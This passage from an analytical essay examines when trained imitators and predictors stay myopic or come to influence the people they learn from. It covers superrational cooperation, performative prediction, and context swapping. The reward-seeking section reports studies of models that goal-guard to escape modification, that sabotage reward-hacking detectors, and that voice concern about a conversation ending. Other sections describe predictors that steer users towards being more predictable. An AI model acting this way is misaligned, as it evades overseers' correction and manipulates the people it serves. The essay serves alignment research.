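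Dai's predictor would have to break out of a sealed system to change a label. A machine with a recurring demonstrator can change one through its ordinary reports, because the analyst who reads this week's report supplies next week's label. Premise 3 requires the unnatural agent here, one that may know how its reports change the analyst but never chooses a report because of that effect.

### A messy boundary

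Dai thought gradient descent would remove a far-sighted aim if one appeared, because the gradient for a single episode leads away from anything that raises the current loss in order to lower later ones.

Hubinger, commenting under the same post, distinguished two ways a model could become non-myopic. Population-based training can reward performance across episodes, in which case the cause is the training objective. But ordinary training might also produce a far-sighted model because of its *inductive biases*, its tendency to produce some kinds of model more readily than others. Hubinger considered this quite plausible, since far-sighted agents might be simpler or more natural.

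Dai replied that such a model was unlikely to be a local minimum, a point where every small change makes the current loss worse. A far-sighted model probably has some parameters that control how far ahead it looks. Turning them down would lower the current loss, so gradient descent would keep turning them down until the model was fully myopic.

Hubinger disagreed. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor applies to steps within an episode, and a strict boundary excludes everything after it. That boundary is less clear for an agent acting in the real world, where one episode influences the next. Hubinger thought the natural generalisation for such an agent was to keep using something like its discount factor past the boundary. Dai answered that he had been thinking of supervised learning, where an episode need not have steps, and asked why designers couldn't also set the per-step discount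 factor to zero.

The two were largely talking about different arrangements, and the analyst who brings one problem a week fits Dai's. Take the analyst who uses two methods 30 percent of the time each and two others 20 percent each, and whose habits move halfway towards each report. Suppose the machine minimises this week's loss plus *k* times next week's. Its best report exaggerates the favoured methods:

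| Weight on next week (k) | Exaggeration of each favoured method | Extra loss this week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 0.011 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.4 points | 0.0022 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.25 points | 0.00007 bits |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering *k* always lowers the current loss, so the loss has no local minimum at any *k* above zero, and Dai is right about this case. But the pressure to lower *k* weakens as *k* shrinks. When *k* is 0.1, the machine's loss is only 0.00007 bits a week higher than at zero, a difference that noise in training could easily hide. If *k* stayed at 0.1 for a year, the analyst's use of each favoured method would rise from 30 to roughly 40 percent.

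Hubinger's argument is stronger when the analyst brings a problem every day and the company scores the week as a whole. Looking ahead from Monday to Friday then improves the score, so training produces a machine that looks ahead. To look no further than Friday, the machine must also represent where the week ends and treat the following Monday differently from Friday. A habit of always looking a few days ahead is simpler, and applying it on Friday may add little loss.

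Training can act on an aim only through the behaviour it produces. If the machine learns from old recordings and knows that its reports can't affect them, it has no reason to exaggerate, whatever the value of *k*. The loss then doesn't depend on *k*, so training does not discourage a far-sighted aim, which could survive until the machine meets a person it can influence.

A commenter named Ofer illustrated the importance of the learning rule with an imaginary algorithm that checks only whether the model achieved the current episode's goal, and randomises all its parameters if it failed. Any model that lasts under this rule must succeed in episode after episode, and it might do so by making later ones easier. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that such an algorithm optimises total performance across episodes, and that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly,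 to optimising performance within an episode. Ofer later withdrew the suggestion that his argument applied to common practical algorithms. However, Christiano was describing what the training algorithm optimises, and he treated the aims of the resulting model as a separate problem.

### Pressing the button

A model that doesn't care about the future might still act as if it did. Xu and Hubinger illustrate this with a button that gives an agent 1 point of reward now and takes 10 points from the next episode's agent. They assume each agent wants only its own reward in its own episode.

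| | Previous agent pressed | Previous agent refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −9 | 1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

Pressing earns one more point in either column, so an agent that treats the past as fixed will press. But the previous agent was probably running the same model and reasoning in the same way. An agent might conclude that if it presses, its predecessor pressed too, leaving it with −9, and that if it refrains, its predecessor refrained, leaving it with 0. This is *superrationality*, cooperation based on the expectation that similar reasoners will reach the same decision. The agents needn't be perfect copies, because by this reasoning refraining has the higher expected score whenever the agent thinks there is more than a 55 percent chance that its predecessor made the same choice.

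The same reasoning applies to the version of the analyst whose habits last a week. A machine that expects last week's copy to have made the same choice will compare a loss of 2 bits if reports are accurate in both weeks with 1.5 bits if they are simplified in both. It simplifies, even though its aim is to reduce only this week's loss. The probability of a match must be above 75 percent here, because simplifying gives up half of what the machine gains if last week's copy also simplified, whereas refraining from the button gives up only a tenth of the corresponding gain.

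Uncertainty about the current step can have a similar effect. In another version of the button, pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know its own step might be one of them, so it has to take the penalty into account. If it puts more than 10 percent probability on being past step 1,000, the expected penalty exceeds the 1 point it gains by pressing, so it refrains.

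The machine might not be able to tell whether the analyst is new or has been reading its reports for weeks. In the original four-method example, sending the same oversimplified report every week gives a loss of 3 bits in the first week and about 1.1 bits in each later week, because the report then fits the narrowed analyst. Honest reports that kept all four methods in use would give a loss of 2 bits every week. A machine that treats its decision as settling every week's report would oversimplify if it assigned a probability above about 53 percent to being in a later week. This case still depends on superrational reasoning. A machine that took earlier weeks as given would have nothing to gain, since the analyst's habits would already be fixed. A record of the analyst's recent work would also remove most of the uncertainty.

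Myopic cognition also does not determine what a model aims at. Xu and Hubinger note that an agent could myopically pursue the goal "do not press the button". Similarly, a model might aim to make the analyst's work look simple this week, and narrow what the analyst does without considering the following week.

### How training treats cooperation between copies

A later comment under *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that policy-gradient training pushes reward-seeking agents to defect in dilemmas like these. The inherited penalty cancels on average, as in Krueger's second unit test, leaving only the 1 point for pressing. An agent that refrained out of loyalty to its copies would gradually learn to press if training included situations similar enough to this one.

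The correction can be very slow for an agent whose reasoning almost always leads it to refrain, because it rarely receives the point that would reinforce pressing. If the agent presses with probability *p*, the average push towards pressing is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.001 at *p* = 0.001.

An imitator that learns from log loss doesn't have this difficulty. Its loss compares the whole report with what the analyst did, so training corrects every simplified report, even before the imitator has produced an accurate one.

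The commenter worried more about an agent's uncertainty about its position, because training might do little or nothing to shape that uncertainty. Xu and Hubinger suggest a "dumb decision theory" for agents that never cooperate with their copies and always think they know who they are. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions only by what they cause, fits much of this description. But an agent that follows it may have reason to replace it, because it gets worse results in many such problems.

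### Approval instead of imitation

In a 2020 debate with Hubinger, AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against relying on myopic training for safety. To train a useful system this way, someone has to score each action by its likely long-term consequences. The model gets this score immediately, but it has to reason about those consequences to score well. Ngo concluded that this gives the model much the same incentives as training on the consequences themselves.

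*Open Problems with Myopia* adapts one of Ngo's examples. An agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve, while one who doesn't read it can't judge what the novel will do to its readers. If supervisors reject whatever they can't judge, the agent can take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

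Hubinger answered that Ngo had changed the subject from imitation to approval. In imitation, a distance metric compares the output with what a person did, and no person evaluates the output. Another participant saw no reason why a model should develop more myopic cognition when a program, rather than a person, does the scoring.

Hubinger's distinction matters for the analyst's machine because nobody has to forecast a report's consequences. But the protection is incomplete when the demonstrator returns. Although a report can't change the distance metric itself, it can persuade the analyst, whose behaviour the metric will use next week.

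Imitating people also requires some long-term reasoning, because people plan. A machine that imitates an analyst with a five-year plan has to work out what a person with that plan would do. But this reasoning serves the analyst's goals, so it gives the machine no reason to make the analyst easier to predict unless the analyst would want that.

Some researchers accept that approval must look ahead and make only the training update myopic. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, discusses a method that optimises each action myopically against a human's sense of whether it is generally good, to stop models from gaming their reward over several steps. In a discussion under *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant worried that a setup designed to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones too. The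 other agreed and saw this as a reason to use the method even where training is already short-sighted, but thought the worry supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed".

### Would a predictor model its own effects?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a reason to expect an imitator to stay myopic internally. They are responding to a worry Eliezer Yudkowsky raised in 2008. Predicting people well may require choosing what to think about, so an advanced predictor might contain a *subagent*, a goal-directed subroutine that makes those choices. Control over the world would help the subagent predict accurately, as it would help with most goals.

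Cohen and Hutter compare two models that the subagent might have of the consequences of its actions. Model N covers only the computation that produces the prediction, and ends when that computation ends. Model M includes the computer on Earth that runs the computation, and what the subagent's actions might do to the rest of the world. The subagent can know a great deal about the world under either model, as it must to predict people, but only Model M connects its actions to that world.

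They argue that the subagent will settle on Model N:

- Its actions have never had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation finished, so Model N explains everything it has experienced.
- Whatever happens after the prediction is irrelevant to the goal of making that prediction accurate.
- Model N is much simpler. Model M has to specify what would happen if the subagent took actions that it never actually takes, and even a perfect description of Earth doesn't include that.

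Later in the paper, when discussing models that behave well in training for ulterior reasons, Cohen and Hutter add that the subagent only needs to model how the world influences the network, because "it never observes the neural network impact the real world".

A returning demonstrator makes that statement false. The analyst reads the first week's report, which affects the second week's data. The earlier claim about effects during the computation still holds, because the analyst reads the report only after the machine has finished it. A subagent that aims only at one prediction can therefore ignore its effect on the analyst. But the network as a whole now predicts better if it represents that effect. In the original example, a machine that ignored the influence of its oversimplified report would still spread its second-week prediction over all four methods, and its loss would be 2 bits instead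 of 1.

Cohen and Hutter's appeal to simplicity is therefore much weaker here. The link from reports to people makes the model more complicated, but it also lowers the loss. Because reports vary from week to week, the data also contain evidence of how different reports affect the analyst, which is roughly the information that was supposed to make Model M more complex. Their point about the goal still holds, however. Being able to predict how a report will change the analyst gives the machine no reason to cause that change unless its goal also covers later predictions. Xie's single-meeting learner, for example, could predict how its partner would change but didn't try to steer the change.

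Their broadest argument is that no human has ever taken total control of humanity, so an imitator that did would be imitating humans extremely poorly, and training on human behaviour pushes strongly against that. Nothing similar protects the analyst, because a successful oversimplification makes the machine a more accurate imitator.

Cohen and Hutter think training would gradually remove a far-sighted aim that a machine hid by imitating faithfully until training ended. A subagent that only approves the output of an honest imitator in the same network during training could be replaced by a constant "yes", so gradient updates would tend to put its weights to better use. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

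### Reward-seeking language models

Recent work on how far ahead trained models aim is mostly about reinforcement learning, and much of it is still theoretical. In July 2026, OpenAI defined *reward-seeking* as a model representing its grader and basing its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification.

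Reward-seeking can look exactly like good behaviour. In an example from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), a model sees that it could cheat on a coding task but does the task properly because it expects a grader to catch the cheating.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) compares models that want reward only for the current episode with models that want it for every copy of themselves. Early in training, models may more naturally develop the second kind of aim. The text they learn from usually refers to an AI by a single name, and developers often train a consistent character into it, so a model's idea of itself may cover all its conversations. In one experiment, researchers deliberately built a model to exhibit reward hacking, then asked it to write instructions for detecting reward hacking, and it wrote faulty ones. The instructions wouldn't have been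 used in that episode, so the sabotage could increase reward only in other episodes. The post treats this as weak evidence because of how the researchers built the model. As evidence on the other side, it notes that Claude 4.6 Opus sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, as if it partly identified with that one conversation.

The post argues that contact between episodes trains out far-sighted aims. In a *confession*, for example, a model is rewarded in a separate episode for honestly reporting what it did in an earlier one. A model that cared about reward in future episodes might hide a trick so that developers don't block it, and would then score worse on the confession. Models that try to make future episodes easier also waste effort in the current one. According to the post, these pressures seem to be absent from current training but will probably appear as developers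 train models together. A recurring demonstrator creates the same kind of contact, which is why the far-sighted machine in the table above scored lower every week.

That pressure could instead teach a model to *goal-guard*, meaning to act short-sightedly during training so that training doesn't change its aims. The post gives reasons to expect each outcome. A small change to the model's idea of itself might be enough to make it short-sighted, and a far-sighted model will often be tempted into mistakes that reveal its aims. But a reward-seeker already pays close attention to how developers oversee it, which is much of what goal-guarding requires, and a goal-guarding model is more likely to pass the developers' tests.

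For near-future reward-seekers, the post tentatively gives 55 percent to models that want reward only in the current episode, 25 percent to far-sighted models that goal-guard, and 20 percent to far-sighted models that don't. These are one researcher's judgements, and they assume that the model seeks reward. A pure imitator has less room to develop an aim that reaches beyond the episode, because its loss corrects each output directly. Still, a combined 45 percent for far-sighted models is far too high for a designer to assume premise 3 without checking.

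A model that wants only the reward for its current action may still have reason to look further ahead. In the February 2026 post *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research raised this possibility. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* describes the risk as responsiveness to a distant party that can credibly advance the model's reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from 2026, warns that such incentives might work even if the distant party never infiltrates the AI project. The analyst's company could create such an incentive by accident. If it announced that after ten weeks it would go back and reward the reports that had led to the lowest losses, a machine that cared only about the reward for this week's report would have to think about all ten weeks.

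A developer could look for such aims by adapting the test of intention that Carroll's team mention. The developer would keep the problem and the analyst's record the same in every trial, but tell the machine in some trials that the analyst will be back next week and in others that the analyst is leaving for good. If the machine simplified only for the analysts who were coming back, it would have an aim that reaches beyond the episode.

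## Influence that needs no later episode

Telling the machine that the analyst is leaving for good would make no difference if the machine could benefit from influencing the analyst within the same week. Premise 4, that changing the demonstrator benefits the machine only in later episodes, rules this out. The four-method example satisfied the premise by design, because the analyst read the machine's probabilities only after choosing a method.

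### Predictions that make themselves true

Now suppose the analyst reads them first. Each week the machine displays the method it rates most likely. The analyst follows the display 70 percent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among all four methods. The analyst therefore uses the displayed method 77.5 percent of the time (70 percent plus a quarter of the remaining 30) and each of the others 7.5 percent. A report with exactly these probabilities has an average loss of

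0.775 × log₂(1/0.775) + 3 × 0.075 × log₂(1/0.075) ≈ 1.13 bits

If the machine had reported 25 percent for each method and displayed no favourite, the analyst would have chosen each method equally often and the loss would have been 2 bits. Both reports match the analyst's resulting choices exactly, so the learner's prediction error, D, is zero either way. The whole 0.87-bit reduction in loss therefore comes from H, the analyst's variability.

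A single-episode objective or a discount factor of zero still counts this saving in full, because the saving is part of the score for the report that caused it. Displaying a favourite doesn't worsen this week's score, so it isn't an investment, and the argument's conclusion doesn't cover it. The saving is the same whichever method the machine displays, so the loss gives the machine no incentive to display the best of the four rather than the worst.

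Keeping the report from the analyst until after the choice would remove this gain.

### When the best score requires an inaccurate report

In that example an accurate report gets the best score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is unusual. When people see a prediction p and react to it, the resulting probabilities are f(p). The prediction is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after people have reacted. For a broad class of smooth functions f, the best-scoring prediction is almost never a fixed point. The result covers log loss, which developers use to train language models.

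The reason is the same as in the earlier example of slight exaggeration, except that the effect on the person now occurs in the same week.

The analyst normally uses two methods 30 percent of the time each and the other two 20 percent each. If reading the report moves the analyst's choices that week halfway from these habits to the report, the accurate report is 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, with a loss of 1.97 bits. The best-scoring report is roughly 69, 16, 7.5 and 7.5 percent, with a loss of 1.90 bits. It overstates one of the two 30 percent methods by nearly 20 points, since the analyst then uses that method only about half the time.

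Oesterheld's team give an example with higher stakes, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The readers' reactions make three predictions accurate: 10, 60 and 90 percent. The accurate predictions of 10 and 90 percent each have a log loss of about 0.47 bits. But a prediction of about 97 percent has the lowest loss, 0.36 bits, and raises the true probability of a run to about 94 percent. Scoring the AI this way would therefore reward it for causing the run.

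To estimate the typical size of such errors, the team simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, using a squared-error score. On average, the best-scoring prediction differed from the probabilities it brought about by the equivalent of moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The simulated reactions were simple and linear, so this result is weak evidence about how real people would react.

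A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a designer who knows a limit on how strongly people react can make the best-scoring prediction as close to accurate as they like. But the rule must then penalize the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds rules that discourage manipulation of two-outcome predictions, in a model where the user can audit the expert. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. A company therefore can't rely on a better loss function to protect an analyst with four methods.

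### Which learners collect the gain

Whether a learner exploits this incentive depends again on the update rule. Suppose a company used REINFORCE and treated a low loss as a reward. The algorithm would try varied reports and make those that came with low losses more likely. In Krueger's prisoner's dilemma, the extra point came from an earlier move, so its effect on the updates cancelled out on average. Here the current report itself lowers the loss, so the effect doesn't cancel out, and the machine would learn to exaggerate.

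Ordinary supervised training treats the analyst's choice as fixed, so it doesn't reward the machine for influencing that choice through its report. With the analyst who goes halfway, the machine would settle on the accurate report of 30, 30, 20 and 20, even though a better score is available. Premise 1 therefore still offers some protection where premise 4 fails. Oesterheld's team suggest that such training could be safer because it leads to accurate predictions without selecting among them by score.

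But with the analyst who follows the display, supervised training can end at the 1.13-bit report even without an incentive for the machine to reach it. If a random error puts one method slightly ahead, the machine displays that method, the analyst follows it, and the next update raises its probability.

A trained model might also pursue the saving deliberately, which would make premise 3 matter within the week as well. Dai worried about this kind of agent, which knows it can affect its own training label. Limiting its aim to the current episode wouldn't help.

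Shortening the optimization horizon can strengthen the incentive for some kinds of influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models a recommender that can show a user clickbait, which earns a higher immediate reward but lowers later rewards because the user becomes disillusioned with the recommendations. With a one-step horizon, the recommender always shows clickbait, but with a longer horizon it doesn't. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

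The analyst could be in the user's position. If the analyst eventually learned from weeks of exaggerated reports to ignore the machine, the company would lose the benefit of the display. That loss would count under an objective covering the whole year, but not under a weekly one.

### Drift towards a stable point

Influence can also occur without any incentive. Krueger and colleagues note that a behaviour may still happen incidentally when the incentive for it is hidden. In their simulated news feed, user interests drifted even without an outer loop, because the simulation had drift built in.

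Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the mathematics for where such drift leads. Let R(a, b) be the average loss of model b on the data that people produce while model a is in use. They define two kinds of model:

- A model s is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that s brings about. In symbols, b = s minimises R(s, b).
- A model o is *performatively optimal* if no other model does better on the data that it would bring about itself. In symbols, a = o minimises R(a, a).

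Finding a stable model, unlike finding the optimal one, does not require accounting for a model's effect on people. A company can train a model on current data, release it, collect new data and train again. This training is myopic because each round treats the latest data as fixed. If the process settles, it settles at a stable model.

Perdomo's team show the difference by adapting a coin-flipping problem, which also fits the analyst. Suppose the analyst, if left alone, would choose method A over method B 70 percent of the time on a certain kind of problem. The analyst reads the report first and shifts towards the method it favours by one fifth of the distance between the report and 50 percent. The company scores the machine by squared error.

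The first model, trained on the analyst's old habits, outputs 70 percent. After reading this, the analyst uses A 74 percent of the time. The retrained model outputs 74 percent, the analyst's use of A rises to 74.8 percent, and with repeated retraining both figures approach 75 percent.

| Model | Report for A | Analyst's use of A | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old habits, report never shown | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
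| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Each retraining fitted the model only to the most recent data. Yet the analyst moved three-quarters as far as a machine that fully exploited its influence would have pushed them, and the loss fell by 84 percent of the maximum possible reduction. In this example, hiding the incentive prevents the exaggeration in the report but only a quarter of the change in the analyst.

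Perdomo's team prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly people react: it is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least the loss curves upward around its minimum. Under this condition, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one. If people react weakly, the model therefore drifts only a limited amount and soon stops.

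Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe people who act exactly when the model predicts that they probably won't, so retraining alternates between two predictions forever. Neural networks don't generally satisfy the curvature condition on their weights, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on a network's predictions rather than its weights. This is also more realistic for the analyst, who reads the reports and never sees the weights.

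When people's reactions allow several stable predictions, accidents can determine which one results. In the bank-run example, suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaced its prediction with the frequency of runs that followed the previous one. The prediction would fall to 10 percent if it started just below 60 percent, and rise to 90 percent if it started just above. The analyst who follows the display could settle on any of the four methods for equally arbitrary reasons.

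The drift doesn't have to benefit the machine. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which the only stable model has the highest possible loss once its effect on people is included. With one set of numbers that fits their example, retraining shrinks the model's single parameter by a quarter each round, and the loss rises from −0.25 to 0. An observer who looked for influence by checking whether the machine had gained would miss this case.

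Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system can manipulate people without an incentive to do so, though their example is a randomly initialised system that does this by extremely unlikely chance. They expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. They may be right about manipulation, but drift towards a stable point does not depend on an unlikely initialisation, because it results from retraining the model on data from people who react to it.

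### How far people move towards a suggestion

The 70 percent in the first example was an assumption. Experiments give some idea of how strongly people follow what a machine shows them, though few measure a predictor's loss directly.

The keyboard in the 2020 captioning experiment suggested three words before the writer typed the next one, so it influenced the writer within the episode. A keyboard scored on one caption at a time would have benefited immediately from the six-point rise in predictable words. Arnold and colleagues also report that captions became shorter, which would lower the loss further if the company summed it over words. Premise 4 therefore looks false for word prediction, though the effect is modest.

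Longer suggestions seem to have more influence. In a dissertation, Arnold (2020) found that suggesting whole phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words, and that phrases biased towards positive sentiment led people to write more positive text. Later work examined opinions instead of wording. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose AI assistant was biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI.

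*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 47 people wrote both with and without an AI suggestion. It measured how much their writing resembled the AI's own output, which is close to what an imitation loss measures. The effect size in the table is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across participants.

| Similarity to the AI's text | Without AI | With AI | Effect size | p |
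|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.29 | 0.050 |
| Sentence structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.33 | 0.029 |
| Overall meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.26 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment about each aspect of the topic | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.44 | 0.004 |

Only the sentiment result would survive a strict correction for testing four measures. The effects came mainly from an analytical task, in which the AI gave a complete answer. In a creative task, where it offered a scaffold, only the sentiment measure rose significantly. An imitator would therefore probably gain more within the episode by displaying finished answers than by displaying hints.

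A simpler task gives a clearer estimate of how often people follow a machine. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 32.72 percent of trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3 percent where it agreed. A machine scored on people's final answers would have made nearly a third fewer errors in the same trial without getting better at predicting people. If the analyst followed the display at that rate, the best achievable loss would be 1.80 bits instead of 1.13. An experienced analyst might follow it less often, because the faces were ambiguous and the experimenters told participants that the AI was trained for the task.

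Working with the biased AI in that experiment increased people's own bias. A much larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, found a similar shift in political opinions. According to its preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments wrote about societal issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their opinions moved towards the AI's position in their writing and in a survey afterwards.

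Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased suggestions shifted people's opinions by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even when they did not accept the suggested text. Most noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Because the researchers chose the bias in advance, the study is direct evidence that an assistant can influence people without having an incentive to do so. It also suggests that warning an analyst about the machine's errors may not stop the analyst from absorbing them. But a survey taken straight after writing can't show whether the change lasts.

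People may also adapt to a learner because of how its designers collect the data. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused such adaptation in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Algorithms that learn from human preferences assume a rule for how people choose between two recorded stretches of behaviour. The rule might be that people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward, or the one closer to the best possible decisions. The researchers showed people the quantities behind a rule, trained them to follow it, or reworded the question. Each intervention made people's answers fit at least one assumed rule significantly better. Training sometimes failed to carry over to a new task, possibly because of fatigue.

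In these experiments the designers influenced people, aiming to change how they expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Even so, the learner's loss can fall before it has shown its teachers anything, because they have become easier to model. Hatgis-Kessell's team also cite earlier findings that annotators adjust their answers when they believe the answers will shape a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they want. A demonstrator who knows about the imitator may therefore act differently from the first episode onward, whatever the imitator's objective.

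People can also come to rely on a machine within a single session. Two participants interviewed for *Reactive Writers* said they read the AI's suggestions carefully at first and later accepted them without reading to the end. One said this began after the fourth sentence, when "I kinda started believing in it". Repeated agreement seemed to build this trust, and participants remained confident they were in control. If a company scored a whole essay as one episode, a machine could gain by agreeing with the writer in the opening sentences and then steering the rest towards text that was easier to predict.

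## Moving learners between demonstrators

The machine that oversimplifies in the first week benefits only if it advises the same analyst later. Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of an environment so that none benefits later from its own earlier actions. This does not prevent influence that lowers the loss within the same week, because the machine benefits before it moves.

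### A fixed rotation

The algorithm trains N learners in parallel, in N copies of the same or a similar environment. In Krueger and colleagues' version, learner i works at time step t in copy

j = (i + t) mod N

where "mod N" means that the numbering starts again at zero after N − 1. With five learners, learner 3 works in copy 3 at step 0, in copy 4 at step 1 and in copy 0 at step 2. At each step it makes an observation, acts, receives its reward and moves on. It gets back to copy 3 at step 5.

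N should be larger than the outer loop's interval, so that no learner works in the same copy twice before the next comparison. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence one another.

Suppose five machines advise five analysts for ten weeks, and one machine oversimplifies once, in the first week. Its analyst then permanently drops two of the four methods. Every machine can see every analyst's record and, apart from that one oversimplification, predicts as well as possible.

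| | Machine that oversimplified | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Each machine keeps its own analyst | 12 bits | 20 bits |
| Machines rotate every week | 20 bits | 18 bits |

With rotation, the machine that incurred the extra bit is not paired with its analyst again until week six, when it saves one bit, which offsets the extra one. Each of the other machines is paired with that analyst twice and saves two bits. The first machine never catches up, however long the rotation continues, because all the machines share the savings equally and only it incurred the extra bit.

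If an imitator is trained by gradient descent, its updates already don't depend on what happens in later weeks. Moving it between demonstrators guards against other processes, such as population-based training, that might reward it for what happens in those weeks.

### The next learner collects

Population-based training selects agents by relative performance. In the prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move, an agent that isn't swapped loses half a point by cooperating and gains a full point at the next step. With swapping, another agent gets that point. In a population of ten, cooperating then lowers an agent's own score by ½ and raises the average of the other nine by 1/9, so its relative score falls by about 0.61.

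The earlier example of five agents has a very different outcome with swapping. The start and the copying rule are the same, but B now always takes over the copy that A has just left, C takes over from B, and so on round to A, which takes over from E.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Copies A onto B |
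| 2 | Defects, 0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Copies A onto B |
| 3 | Defects, 0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Copies A onto C |
| 4 | Defects, 0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Copies A onto B |
| 5 | Defects, 0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperates, 0 | Copies A onto D |
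| 6 | Defects, 0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Copies A onto B |
| 7 | Defects, 0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperates, −1 | Copies A onto E |

When agent A defects, the next agent suffers the consequences instead of A. After seven steps with swapping, all five agents defect, which is the myopic behaviour the designers want. Without swapping, all five are cooperating again by that point.

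### Two tests passed and a simulation unchanged

In both unit tests, swapping made learners under population-based training behave much like learners with no outer loop. Krueger's team found that swapping also worked when the outer loop was REINFORCE.

The main exception was a population of 10 agents that the outer loop compared after every step. These agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. The team offer no explanation, and the population was large enough for the interval, since 10 is well above 1. Chance probably contributes. An agent's score depends twice as much on the move it inherits as on its own move, so a cooperator that follows a cooperator scores 0 and outranks a defector that follows a defector, which scores −0.5. In a population this small, a few cooperators that happen to follow other cooperators can produce many copies.

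Swapping also fixed the Q-learners, a third of which had come to cooperate most of the time without any outer loop. With swapping, none did. If the previous move belongs to another learner, and that learner cooperates in a fraction q of steps whatever this one does, then

average reward for cooperating = q − 1

average reward for defecting = q − ½

Defecting is ahead by half a point for every value of q, so the learner's running averages no longer mislead it.

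Swapping didn't help in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. Combined with population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audiences shifted. Without population-based training, it mainly made the recommenders learn worse. The team had expected problems because the copies of the site grew different during training, so the best recommendation in one copy could be a poor one in the next. They consider the method inappropriate there and ran the experiment for completeness.

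Their explanation fits the poor learning better than it fits the undiminished shift. With 20 recommenders and an interval of 10, no recommender could return to an audience before the next comparison. If selection had been rewarding recommenders for investing in their own audiences, swapping should have removed at least some of that reward. Perhaps copying had made the recommenders so similar that an audience shaped by one suited the next, or perhaps less of the extra shift came from investment than the team concluded.

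### Assigning people at random

A company can't copy an analyst, but it can move its machines among several analysts. If it assigns them at random each week from a pool of N people, a machine has a 1/N chance of being assigned to the same person the following week. This reduces the chance that a machine will benefit later from influencing someone, but doesn't eliminate it.

In the earlier case of slight exaggeration, a machine that counted next week's loss in full did best by overstating each favoured method by about 3 percentage points. With ten analysts and random assignment, it would get on average only a tenth of the reduction in next week's loss, and its best exaggeration would be about a quarter of a point. No finite pool of analysts reduces the best exaggeration to zero, because a slight enough exaggeration always prevents more expected loss than it causes.

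Lasting influence weakens the protection further. Suppose a machine loses one bit by changing an analyst permanently, then saves one bit at every later meeting with that analyst. On average, it breaks even after N weeks, so swapping among ten analysts would delay the break-even point by a couple of months. A machine that minimised its total loss over several years would still have a reason to influence the analyst, even though it would fall behind its rivals by doing so.

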